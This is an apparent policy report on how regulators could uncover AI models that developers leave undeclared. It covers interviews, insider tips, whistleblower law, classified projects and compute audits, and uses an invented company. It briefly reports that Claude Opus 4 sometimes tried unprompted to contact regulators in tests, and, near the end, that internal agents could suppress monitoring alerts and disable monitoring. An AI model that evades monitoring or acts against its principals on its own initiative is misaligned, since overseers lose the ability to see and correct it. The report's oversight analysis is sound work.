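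An overseer should get such rules in writing before the first interview, along with the company's promise not to punish anyone for answering. Whistleblower law may protect some employees even without that promise.

### What an assessor may do with an answer

The agreements OpenAI signed with outside assessors in November restrict staff interviews. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

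Apollo also needs OpenAI's attestation, or its own proof, before it can publish what employees tell it. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, if OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

There is a reasonable case for the attestation rule. One engineer may be mistaken about a project they have seen only from the outside. An attestation makes the company answerable for the claim, so the engineer doesn't have to be quoted. The rule covers only publication, so Apollo can still follow up on what it hears in interviews.

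However, this arrangement would work badly for finding an undeclared model. If a storage engineer wanted to tell Apollo about one, OpenAI would probably hear of the approach before the conversation started, because the engineer is unlikely to be on the approved list. If Apollo learned of the model anyway, it would need either its own proof or a signature from OpenAI, the company that had left the model out, and Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. Apollo could still announce that OpenAI had declined to attest to something. Readers would then know that a question existed, though perhaps not what it was.

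Transluce has a different restriction. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it will report publicly which requests for access the company declined. If a faction were hiding a model from the board, reporting to the committee would be more useful than publishing a report.

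### Compartmented projects

Developers compartmentalize projects for ordinary security reasons, telling each person only what their task requires. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that while OpenAI was building its o1 model, staff on the project had to check that a colleague was also part of it before discussing it in shared office spaces. In such a company, most employees can truthfully say they know of no undeclared model, even if one exists.

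Suppose that 10 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a hidden model, and an overseer interviews 15 people at random, about as many as METR interviewed at Anthropic. The chance that at least one of them knows about the model is 14 per cent. If those who know admit it only half the time, the chance that at least one interviewee reveals it is 7 per cent.

Choosing interviewees by role improves the odds of reaching someone who knows about a hidden model. If two of the company's 20 cluster operators have had to restart the model's jobs, interviewing ten of the 20 at random gives a 76 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the two, and interviewing all 20 makes it certain. But if the project has its own machines and operators, none of the 20 will know about it, and all 20 can truthfully sign attestations that they know of no other model. The overseer should then record that 20 operators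 knew of no other model, which is a much weaker claim than that no other model exists.

The wording of the questions matters too, because staff may have seen evidence of a project without knowing that it exists. During the Second World War, thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the first atomic bomb by watching dials and turning knobs, and most learned what the plant was for only after Hiroshima. They could honestly have denied knowing of a secret weapon, but if asked what went into the plant and what came out, many could have described enormous deliveries and almost no product. An operator at an AI developer may likewise know nothing of a hidden model but be able to say that 4,000 chips sit in a part of the cluster that the operators can't see into.

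People outside a compartment may also notice who has gone into it. An interviewer can ask which colleagues have changed teams or stopped talking about their work. The overseer can then compare the payroll with the staff assigned to each declared project, and interview anyone not assigned to one. If Larkfield employs 60 researchers and its declared projects account for 52, the overseer would interview the other eight first.

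## Receiving and protecting tips from insiders

A tip about a hidden model can come from anyone who knows about it, including someone whose job the overseer has never heard of, whereas an interview reaches only the people the overseer thinks to ask. Fraud investigators often overstate the evidence when they say that tips are the main way hidden corporate activity comes to light.

### How often tips expose fraud

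The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 per cent of these frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. External auditors found about 2 per cent. Employees sent 55 per cent of the tips, and most of the others came from customers, suppliers and anonymous sources.

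Dyck, Morse and Zingales found a smaller role for insiders in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; *Journal of Finance*, 2010). They studied 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at US companies with more than $750 million in assets, reading about 800 news articles on each to work out who first brought it to light. The company itself exposed 64 of them, often after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed about 15 per cent, the media and industry regulators 13 per cent each, auditors 10 per cent, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission 7 per cent.

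The gap between 43 and 17 per cent comes partly from different counting methods. ACFE's figure includes tips from customers and suppliers, and employees' tips alone exposed about 24 per cent of its cases. Dyck and colleagues credit a journalist with exposing a fraud even if an employee secretly tipped her off, and acknowledge that this could understate the role of employees.

The two studies also cover different kinds of fraud. In 90 per cent of ACFE's cases, somebody stole or misused the employer's assets, and 59 per cent of the investigators worked in-house. An employee who reports a colleague for theft is usually helping the company. Dyck and colleagues studied companies that had allegedly misled their investors, so an employee who spoke up was accusing her own employer. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82 per cent said that the company had fired them, forced them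 out or significantly changed their duties.

If a faction hides a model from the rest of an AI company, an employee who notices is in roughly the position of ACFE's tipsters. If the leadership is hiding it, the employee is in the more dangerous position of the whistleblowers in the other study. In either case, short sellers and journalists would find little evidence on their own of a model kept inside the company, so insiders would probably expose a larger share of hidden models than of investor frauds.

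### The frauds that nobody exposed

Both studies include only frauds that somebody discovered. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023), by the same economists, estimates how many went undetected, using the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large American public companies. Its former clients had to hire new auditors, and reporters and short sellers were searching those companies for frauds like Enron's.

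The economists assumed that, before the collapse, fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as among other companies. If close scrutiny exposes three times as many frauds as normal scrutiny does in a similar group, then normal scrutiny exposes at most a third of all frauds, because even close scrutiny must have missed some. Their best estimate of this upper bound was 33 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 24 to 45 per cent.

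Employees exposed about 26 of the 216 frauds in the earlier study, or 12 per cent. If only a third of all frauds came to light, employees exposed about 4 per cent of the total. This figure is rough because it combines different samples and definitions of fraud, but it means that an overseer who hears nothing from insiders has learned very little about whether a company is hiding something.

### Where AI staff can report

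Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers of frontier models from using a contract or policy to stop a "covered employee" from disclosing certain dangers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents. That definition fits a safety team but probably leaves out the cluster operators, storage engineers and billing staff who are most likely to notice an undeclared model.

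The protection also depends on whom the employee tells. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor signed Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections* lists the state's attorney general, federal authorities and internal compliance officers as recipients. An engineer who told METR or a newspaper would not be protected under SB 53. The information also has to concern a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Since SB 53 doesn't require a list of models, an employee could know that her company had an undisclosed model without knowing whether it had broken the law.

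Large developers must also let covered employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company must update the employee who reported every month on its investigation, and summarise the reports for its officers and directors every quarter. These summaries could alert the board to a project run by a faction within the company. If the directors already know about the project, an internal report mainly warns them that somebody has noticed it.

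Employees outside SB 53's definition can rely on California's older whistleblower law, which covers staff in any job who tell a government agency about what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. Kwon and Casper found no whistleblower protection in New York's RAISE Act as it stood in January 2026, so staff there also depend on general employment law.

In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the AI Act. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and the office can send them questions without learning who they are. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that the two were unconnected. These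 protections apply through the national laws of EU countries, so an engineer in San Francisco could probably use the tool but not rely on the directive if her employer dismissed her.

The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January if Congress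 doesn't pass it.

The two bills would work better together. Hiding a model currently breaches no general federal duty, so an employee who reported a hidden model under Grassley's bill would have to argue that it was dangerous. If the FRONTIER Act also passed, a developer's false report to the government about its internal use of models could itself be the breach the employee reports.

The SEC is the only one of these bodies that pays for information. If a tip leads to penalties above $1 million, the tipster receives 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. In the year to September 2024 the agency awarded about $255 million to 47 people. It received almost 25,000 tips that year, though two people sent more than half of them. The programme covers only breaches of securities law, so an AI employee would have to show that the company had misled investors, for example by telling them it had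 stopped work on a type of model it was still training.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who later spoke publicly about Microsoft's tests in India, refused to sign with nearly $2 million at stake. After press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares, and it released most former staff from the promise.

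In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. California's SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. It protects covered employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law.

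Retaliation remains hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part and gave another reason, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, either in her case or in those of the three researchers the company dismissed that autumn.

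### Handling a tip

The overseer's first duty is to avoid exposing the source. One official should receive the tip, store the source's name separately from it, and ask how many people could have known the same facts. If only four people could, almost any specific question to the company will identify the source. Leaked documents are a particular risk because a company can give each recipient a slightly different version and trace a leaked copy, so the overseer should never show one to the company. The overseer should contact the source only on the source's personal devices and accounts.

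Offering several ways to report helps. In ACFE's survey, 46 per cent of tips that came through a formal channel arrived by web form, 34 per cent by email and 23 per cent by telephone. The median fraud lasted 11 months at organisations with such channels and 17 months at those without, although organisations that set up a channel may be better run in other ways.

The overseer should next secure the records, before the company learns of the investigation. Asking "do you have a model called Dunlin?" gives the people hiding it a reason to delete the weights immediately. An order to preserve records is also a warning if it goes to one company and names one project, so the overseer should send the same general order to every large developer.

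Then the overseer should look for confirmation that the source couldn't have produced. Suppose that one tip in ten about hidden models is true, and that a certain record would match the story in 90 per cent of true cases but only 5 per cent of false ones. If the record matches, the probability that the tip is true rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67 per cent

A second, independent match of the same strength raises the probability to 97 per cent. But a dishonest source could forge a screenshot to match the story whether or not it was true, so a screenshot from such a source leaves the probability at 10 per cent.

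When assessing a tip, records matter more than the source's motive. In the study of large US frauds, 29 per cent of the cases with a named employee also involved a lawsuit over wrongful dismissal. A person with a grievance may exaggerate, but she may also be the only one who no longer risks anything by speaking.

### A tip about Larkfield

Suppose a clerk at the invented developer Larkfield writes to a regulator in November. She processes supplier payments and has seen invoices for 4,000 chips in Sweden, rented since 1 September for a project called Dunlin. She attaches a photograph of one invoice. At half speed, those chips could have performed 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of September, twice the computation Larkfield used to make Heron and its variant without safeguards. Larkfield's declaration for that quarter mentions no Swedish site.

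| Day | What the regulator does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks the clerk who else sees the invoices | Four people do, so any mention of Sweden would point to her |
| 2 | Orders every large developer to keep its payment, storage and job records since July | Nothing yet, but deleting a file is now a breach |
| 3 | Asks all the major cloud providers which large developers rent chips from them | A Swedish provider lists 4,000 chips rented to a Larkfield subsidiary |
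| 10 | Asks that provider for the chips' power readings | The chips have been busy since the first week of September |
| 14 | Visits Larkfield's headquarters without notice and searches its weight storage | Eleven files the size of complete models match nothing on the declaration |
| 14, afternoon | Asks the head of computing to name every site the company has used since July | Either a correction or a false statement on the record |

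The clerk could have faked the photograph, but not the provider's customer list or the power readings. The regulator still needs the stored files to show that the work produced a model.

The regulator has not mentioned "Sweden" or "Dunlin" to anyone at Larkfield. The visit need not look suspicious if the company already receives about 12 a year on random dates. If the provider had listed no such account, the regulator could have closed the case without Larkfield learning that someone had complained.

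No American regulator can currently do all this to check an AI developer's model list. A private assessor would have even less power. With the clerk's permission, it could pass the tip to the attorney general, or it could add the stored weights to a routine request and hope that the company hadn't moved them.

### The number of people who know

Suppose each person who knows about a hidden project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know, the chance that at least one of them reports it is

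1 − 0.99^n

The 1 per cent rate is only illustrative. Nobody seems to have measured the true rate, and the last column of the table shows how much depends on it.

| People who know | 1% rate, one year | 1% rate, three years | 0.1% rate, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% | 1% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% | 2% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 5% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99% | 18% |

With 200 people, the project has an even chance of coming to light within about four months. With ten, that takes almost seven years.

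The calculation probably overstates the chance of a report from a large group, because colleagues influence one another. Suppose that in half of companies nobody would ever report, out of loyalty or fear, and that in the other half each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting in a given year. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that someone reports a project known to 200 people within a year falls from 87 to 49 per cent.

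A small group is less likely to produce a tip, because it has fewer people who could report and each of them is probably less likely to do so. Someone who is one of 200 people can hope to stay anonymous, while one of ten will be an obvious suspect.

### Smaller teams and rewards

AI may reduce the number of people who know about a hidden project. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI was writing about 90 per cent of the company's code, and OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If AI lets 20 people do the work of 200, the yearly chance of a report in the example falls from 87 to 18 per cent, even though the model is just as powerful.

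The number of people who know about a project may not fall that far. A large training run still needs chips, electricity and money, so some people outside the research team would know something about it. The AI systems doing the work also produce logs that an overseer could read, and those systems might report the project themselves. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Opus 4 model, in contrived tests that encouraged it to act boldly, sometimes tried to email regulators or journalists about apparent fraud. But a group hiding a project would have good reason to use a model trained not to do that, and an overseer would need to check an AI model's email very carefully before acting on it.

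Rewards could make each remaining person more likely to speak. The US False Claims Act, which rewarded the Ranbaxy whistleblower, pays whistleblowers 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers from fraud against it. Such cases are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in health care and 14 per cent in other industries. The difference remained after they controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies, but it rests on only 27 employee whistleblowers in total.

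By contrast, they found no sign that legal protection alone had helped. Employees exposed 18 per cent of frauds before a 2002 law strengthened protection for staff of listed companies, and 13 per cent afterwards, though the data covered only about two years after the change. They suggest that keeping a job may be little comfort to someone whose colleagues shun her or whose employer goes bankrupt.

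A common objection is that rewards attract false claims, but in the same study, the share of frivolous lawsuits was lower in health care than elsewhere. AI companies have a stronger objection, which is that an employee hoping for a reward might copy model weights or training secrets to prove her case. The rules could deny payment to anyone who took more than she needed to identify the project.

Brundage and colleagues include rewards for reporting unexplained compute in their highest level of assurance. These rewards make sense because the person reporting doesn't have to know what the project is. A technician who sees a locked room with 4,000 chips that no declared project uses could claim the reward without having heard of Dunlin. Overseers could also check such a report quickly by counting chips and reading meters.

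The reward would have to be large. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent share would be $300,000, far less than the nearly $2 million Kokotajlo was prepared to lose. An industry levy could instead fund a fixed payment for each undeclared chip, which would not depend on the size of a fine. The payment would also have to be high enough early on that staff didn't wait for a hidden cluster to grow before reporting it. A payment per chip would do little to expose a model variant without safeguards, which one engineer might make on a declared cluster in a day.

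## Classified and national-security work

An invoice or a badge record may lead an overseer to a group of staff who say their work is classified. In the United States, government officials classify information when they judge that disclosing it would damage national security. Only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it, and an engineer who described the work to a state regulator could face prosecution. Staff can therefore lawfully refuse to answer, and the overseer can't easily tell whether the refusal is justified.

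### What the laws leave out

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems sold, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. The exclusion covers only exclusive use, so a developer that sells the same model to banks and to a defence ministry still has to notify the Commission about it. According to one of the Act's recitals, a military system comes under the Act if it is used for another purpose, such as policing, even temporarily. The exclusion refers to AI systems, while the duty to notify concerns models, so it is unclear whether a developer would have to declare a model trained only for a defence ministry.

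California, New York and Illinois exclude less, since a company with defence contracts is still a frontier developer under their laws. But all three leave "lawful activity of the federal government" out of the definition of catastrophic risk (text of SB 53 in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026; the Illinois act). The quarterly summaries cover only catastrophic risk, so if the only serious danger from a model comes from an intelligence agency's lawful use of it, the developer can leave the model out of them. The risk that the same model escapes from the developer's own machines should still count, because training it is the company's activity, not the government's.

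Lawmakers added this exclusion by amendment, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under a second, less noticeable exception, SB 53 doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The agency and the developer write the contract, so they can create the conflict themselves. If a contract forbids the developer to mention a project to anyone outside the agency, the developer can argue that it must keep the project out of its reports to the state.

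New York's law has exceptions for university research and the state's Empire AI research consortium, but not for government contractors, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026). The section on duties under other laws, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026), makes no exception for federal contracts. The version of the Illinois bill that passed its first chamber, published by the Illinois General Assembly, doesn't seem to make one either. Federal secrecy law would still override either state's law in a conflict.

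All three states let developers redact published documents to protect national security, as long as they explain, as far as secrecy allows, what kind of information they removed and why. Under the act as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, auditors in Illinois will be entitled to the unredacted versions from 2028. The developer may require auditors to read the documents on its premises without taking notes, and it redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state. An auditor without a clearance still couldn't lawfully read anything classified.

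### Frontier models on classified systems

In June 2024 Anthropic said it was the first company to deploy frontier models on the US government's classified networks (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). A year later it announced Claude Gov, models for national-security customers that refuse less often when handling classified material. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop AI for national-security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

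Anthropic and the Pentagon then disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and by 1 May 2026 it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the move away from Anthropic was about 90 per cent complete and would finish by the end of the month. He added that military users of Maven, a system built by the software company Palantir, were already using ChatGPT and Grok.

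An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

Some of the contract terms are public too. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes how The Intercept, a news outlet, sued for military records on all four companies. The records show that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026). That is a reasonable request for analysts who routinely read about weapons, but meeting it could produce the kind of model variant that an overseer most wants a developer to declare. OpenAI says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous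 weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

There seems to be no public list of the model versions on classified networks, or public figure for how much computing power they use. It isn't known whether any developer has trained a model from scratch for an agency, or what happened to the copies of Claude that the Pentagon stopped using. Under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) tests some advanced models, so at least one body with security clearance can examine them. But developers take part voluntarily, and the NSA is an intelligence agency that may want to use the models itself.

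### Arguments for and against secrecy

Governments have good reasons to hide what classified models do. If a rival state learned that an American model could break into a particular kind of military software, it could replace the software. A list of intelligence analysts' questions would reveal what they don't know. A state emergency office or a small nonprofit is also poorly equipped to protect such material from foreign spies. Defenders of secrecy can add that Congress and the agencies' own inspectors already oversee classified work, so a project not disclosed to California may still have oversight.

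The label "classified" could block every other method of finding a hidden project. The job logs are on a separate network, inspectors can't enter the room, staff can't answer questions, and an employee who tells a newspaper may be committing a crime. A company can't classify its own private project, because only authorised officials can classify information, and only if the government controls it. A presidential order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a breach of the law. But an overseer without a clearance can't check whether either rule has been followed.

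Claims of secret government work have helped a fraudster before. Ronald Rewald, whose Honolulu investment firm collapsed in 1983, said he had been acting for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The CIA had used the firm as cover for some of its people, which made his story harder to dismiss, but a jury convicted him of fraud in 1985.

A dishonest official may be more dangerous than a dishonest company. An official could ask a developer for a model with a hidden loyalty, which Forethought's researchers worry could be used in a coup, and secrecy rules would bind everyone who worked on it.

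The case for secrecy is strongest for a model's abilities and uses. It is much weaker for a project's existence and approximate size, which are most of what an overseer needs to check whether a developer has disclosed all its projects.

### Limits on secrecy in other fields

The US Defense Department protects its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which admit fewer people than ordinary classified projects. The defence secretary must report on them to the congressional defence committees every year, and cannot start a new one until 30 days after notifying them. For a few programmes, the secretary may skip the report and brief only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee.

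Legislators learn from these reports that a programme exists and what it costs, but they still depend on the department for the facts. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress that the Navy's A-12 stealth attack aircraft, a special access programme, was broadly on course. Within weeks its contractors admitted they would miss the schedule and exceed the price ceiling, and a Navy inquiry later found that the programme's managers had known of serious problems. Cheney cancelled the aircraft in January 1991.

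Briefing very few people also weakens oversight. After the attacks of September 2001, the White House told only a handful of legislators that the NSA was intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice-president in 2003 that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme without his staff, whom the rules barred him from consulting. The public learned of it from *The New York Times* in December 2005.

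Securities law has a narrower exemption. Companies that sell shares to the American public must keep accurate books, but since 1977 an agency head with presidential authority has been able to excuse a company from this duty on a national-security matter. The agency head must issue a written directive that states the specific facts, and the directive expires after a year unless renewed. The agency keeps a file of its directives and sends a summary to the two congressional intelligence committees every October. The exemption doesn't permit a company to defraud its investors.

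This leaves a record that someone can check later, and a company that claims the exemption without a directive has no defence. But the public can't see how often agencies have used the exemption, so outsiders can't tell what abuses the committees have caught or missed.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shows that outsiders can examine secret sites and still publish much of what they find. Congress created this independent agency in 1988 to oversee safety at the Energy Department's defence nuclear sites, though not the Navy's reactors. Staff with security clearances work at major sites, and the board regularly publishes reports. It can't fine anyone, but the energy secretary must publicly accept or reject its formal recommendations.

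The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversaw both Los Alamos and the New Mexico repository that took the laboratory's waste, yet in February 2014 a badly packed drum from Los Alamos burst at the repository and released radioactive material. The drum was on the records, but its contents were unsafe. In 2018 the Energy Department issued an order restricting the board's access to information, and Congress had to pass a law to restore it. An AI overseer with cleared staff would need its access written into law from the start.

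### A developer that reports 10 per cent as classified

Suppose a developer has the 100,000-chip cluster described earlier, which can perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP a year. The developer accounts for 90 per cent of that compute and reports the rest as classified, without giving details.

The classified block is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. A training run at California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fit inside it and leave about 10^25 FLOP, enough for three more variants like the one that Larkfield, the invented developer, made without safeguards. In the compute balance with a 2.8 per cent error, the overseer would investigate any unexplained gap above 4.5 per cent. Here it has to accept a gap more than twice as large because the developer has labelled it classified.

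The block may not include a training run, since using 10,000 chips to answer analysts' questions all year would also take up a tenth of the cluster. If a cleared official can confirm how much of the block went to serving users, the table shows the largest training run that could fit in the rest.

| Share of the block confirmed as serving users | Largest run that could fit in the rest |
|---|---|
| None | 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
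| 10% | 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50% | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 91% | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |

Confirming a tenth of the block would be just enough to rule out a run above California's threshold, but the official would have to confirm about nine-tenths to rule out one above the EU's. These figures assume 35 per cent utilisation. At 50 per cent, the block could support a run of 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and the official would have to confirm at least 37 per cent of the block to rule out a run of 10^26.

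A larger developer could hide a training run in a much smaller classified share of its computing. Epoch AI attributes 1.7 million chips to OpenAI, and one per cent of a year's computing on those chips is about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.

### What an overseer could ask for

The least intrusive remedy is to require the developer to declare that it has a classified project, without describing it. Larkfield's form has a line for anything withheld and the legal ground for withholding it. The entry could read "one project, under a contract with a US federal agency". A developer that had such a project and left the line blank would be making a false statement. The entry would seldom reveal much, because the Pentagon has already named many of its suppliers. If the project's existence is secret, the developer could file the entry with a cleared official instead.

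The developer could also declare the project's computing in chip-days, rounded to the nearest 1 per cent of the developer's capacity and divided between training and serving users. The overseer could then complete its compute balance, although the developer could still pass off training as serving users. A real drawback is that a foreign government that obtained the figures would learn roughly how much work the developer does for the state.

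To check a company's claims about classified work, the overseer needs someone with access to that work. It could send a few questions to an official who already has the right clearance, for example in the office of the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. The questions could cover whether a contract exists for the work, whether the declared computing is correct, whether the work produced a new model, and whether anyone uses that model outside the contract. The official could answer yes or no without describing the project. This would expose a company that had called a private project classified, because the agency would have no contract for it.

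It would work less well against a senior official who was abusing the classification label, since the person answering the questions might be easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night in January 2025.

A report to a legislative committee is the most intrusive remedy because it sends details of the project outside the executive branch. Each year the agency would list its classified AI projects, with the computing each used, the models it produced, their safeguards and who can use them. The committee could tell the overseer only whether the total matched what the developer had declared. Committee members don't answer to the president, but as Rockefeller's letter shows, they would need cleared technical staff to make sense of the list. Engineers on a classified project can already lawfully take serious concerns to an inspector general or, under certain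 procedures, to the intelligence committees.

California could probably require developers to declare the existence and size of classified projects, but it would first have to narrow SB 53's exception for federal contracts. California can't make federal officials confirm anything, so the other two remedies would need an act of Congress or the agencies' consent. The European Commission would have even less chance of checking an American classified project, and could at best ask the developer how much computing to leave out of the balance.

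## When the records do not match

An overseer who compares a developer's declaration with invoices, power readings and stored files will find differences, because even honest companies make mistakes. A difference is reason enough to ask the developer about it, but whether it justifies anything more depends on how common undeclared runs are and how often the check raises a false alarm.

### What one alarm is worth

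Suppose that 2 per cent of declarations omit a training run, and that a compute balance flags 95 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the complete ones. Among 1,000 declarations, 20 omit a run, and the balance flags 19 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 complete declarations. Only 19 of the 68 flagged declarations omit a run, so a flag raises the probability of an undeclared run from 2 to 28 per cent. An overseer who accused developers on the basis of a flag alone would be wrong nearly three times out of four.

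Suppose the overseer also searches the company's weight storage, and this search is as accurate as the balance but makes unrelated mistakes. If it also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 88 per cent. If it finds nothing, the probability returns to the original 2 per cent.

Nobody knows what share of declarations are incomplete. If it were 20 per cent, a single alarm would raise the probability that a declaration is incomplete to 83 per cent, but if it were 0.5 per cent, the alarm would raise it to only 9 per cent. An overseer who has already caught a developer in a false statement should start from a higher probability for that developer.

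### Alarms with the same cause

Suppose a scheduler fault deletes a week of jobs from the log of Larkfield, the invented developer. The compute balance and the comparison with Larkfield's cloud bills both use the log, so the fault will set off an alarm in both checks. If four-fifths of the balance's false alarms come from faults that would also set off the comparison, the second alarm raises the probability of undisclosed work only from 28 to 31 per cent.

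Relying on the same records can also produce false reassurance, because a hidden run that Larkfield has relabelled as experiments will pass both checks.

| Two checks | What they share | Value of a second alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Job log and compute balance | The log supplies most of the balance | Very little |
| Internal model menu and access permissions | Often the same administrators | Little |
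| Power readings and cooling units counted from satellite images | The assumed power use of each chip | Moderate |
| Cloud provider's customer list and an unannounced search of weight storage | Almost nothing | High |
| Chip maker's delivery records and separate interviews with cluster operators | Almost nothing, unless the company has briefed the operators | High |

The best pairs of evidence combine a record held by another company with something the overseer saw or heard itself. An overseer should also ask where its evidence first came from, since the same employee may be the source of both a tip and a newspaper article.

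### From a question to a finding

Larkfield declared that it rented 5,000 chips in Norway and trained one small model on them, finishing on 20 August. Suppose the Norwegian provider's power readings show that the chips stayed busy until 30 September. The extra 41 days amount to 205,000 chip-days, or about 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP if the chips ran at half their peak speed.

The overseer should first order Larkfield to preserve its records. The order can name the Norwegian site without exposing an informant, because a routine comparison revealed the gap, not a tip.

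The overseer should then put a narrow question in writing, such as "List every job that ran on the Norwegian chips from 21 August to 30 September, with its owner, its chip-days and the files it produced." Larkfield could answer that from its records within days. A broad request, such as "Please explain your use of the Norwegian site," could get a long, general answer instead. The overseer should set a deadline and have a named person sign the answer. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request and specify what information it wants. It can fine a company for an incomplete or misleading answer, even if it never proves that the company hid a model.

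Larkfield might have one of four innocent explanations. If the scheduler stopped recording jobs, the gap should affect every team that used the site, and somebody probably reported the fault. If the provider counted spare chips that Larkfield never used, or counted the same chips under two contracts, its invoices should show the error. If engineers abandoned a failed run and deleted its checkpoints, there should be error reports, though Larkfield should have declared a run of this size even if it failed.

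The last possibility is a disagreement about definitions. Larkfield may have spent six weeks generating text to train its next model and honestly thought that this did not count as a training run or internal use. A real dispute of this kind arose in February 2026, when a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that also had a high degree of autonomy. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

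A gap in the logs might also have a cause that no employee knows about. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California says in its complaint that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If one of Larkfield's agents had done this, the company could give a wrong answer without being dishonest.

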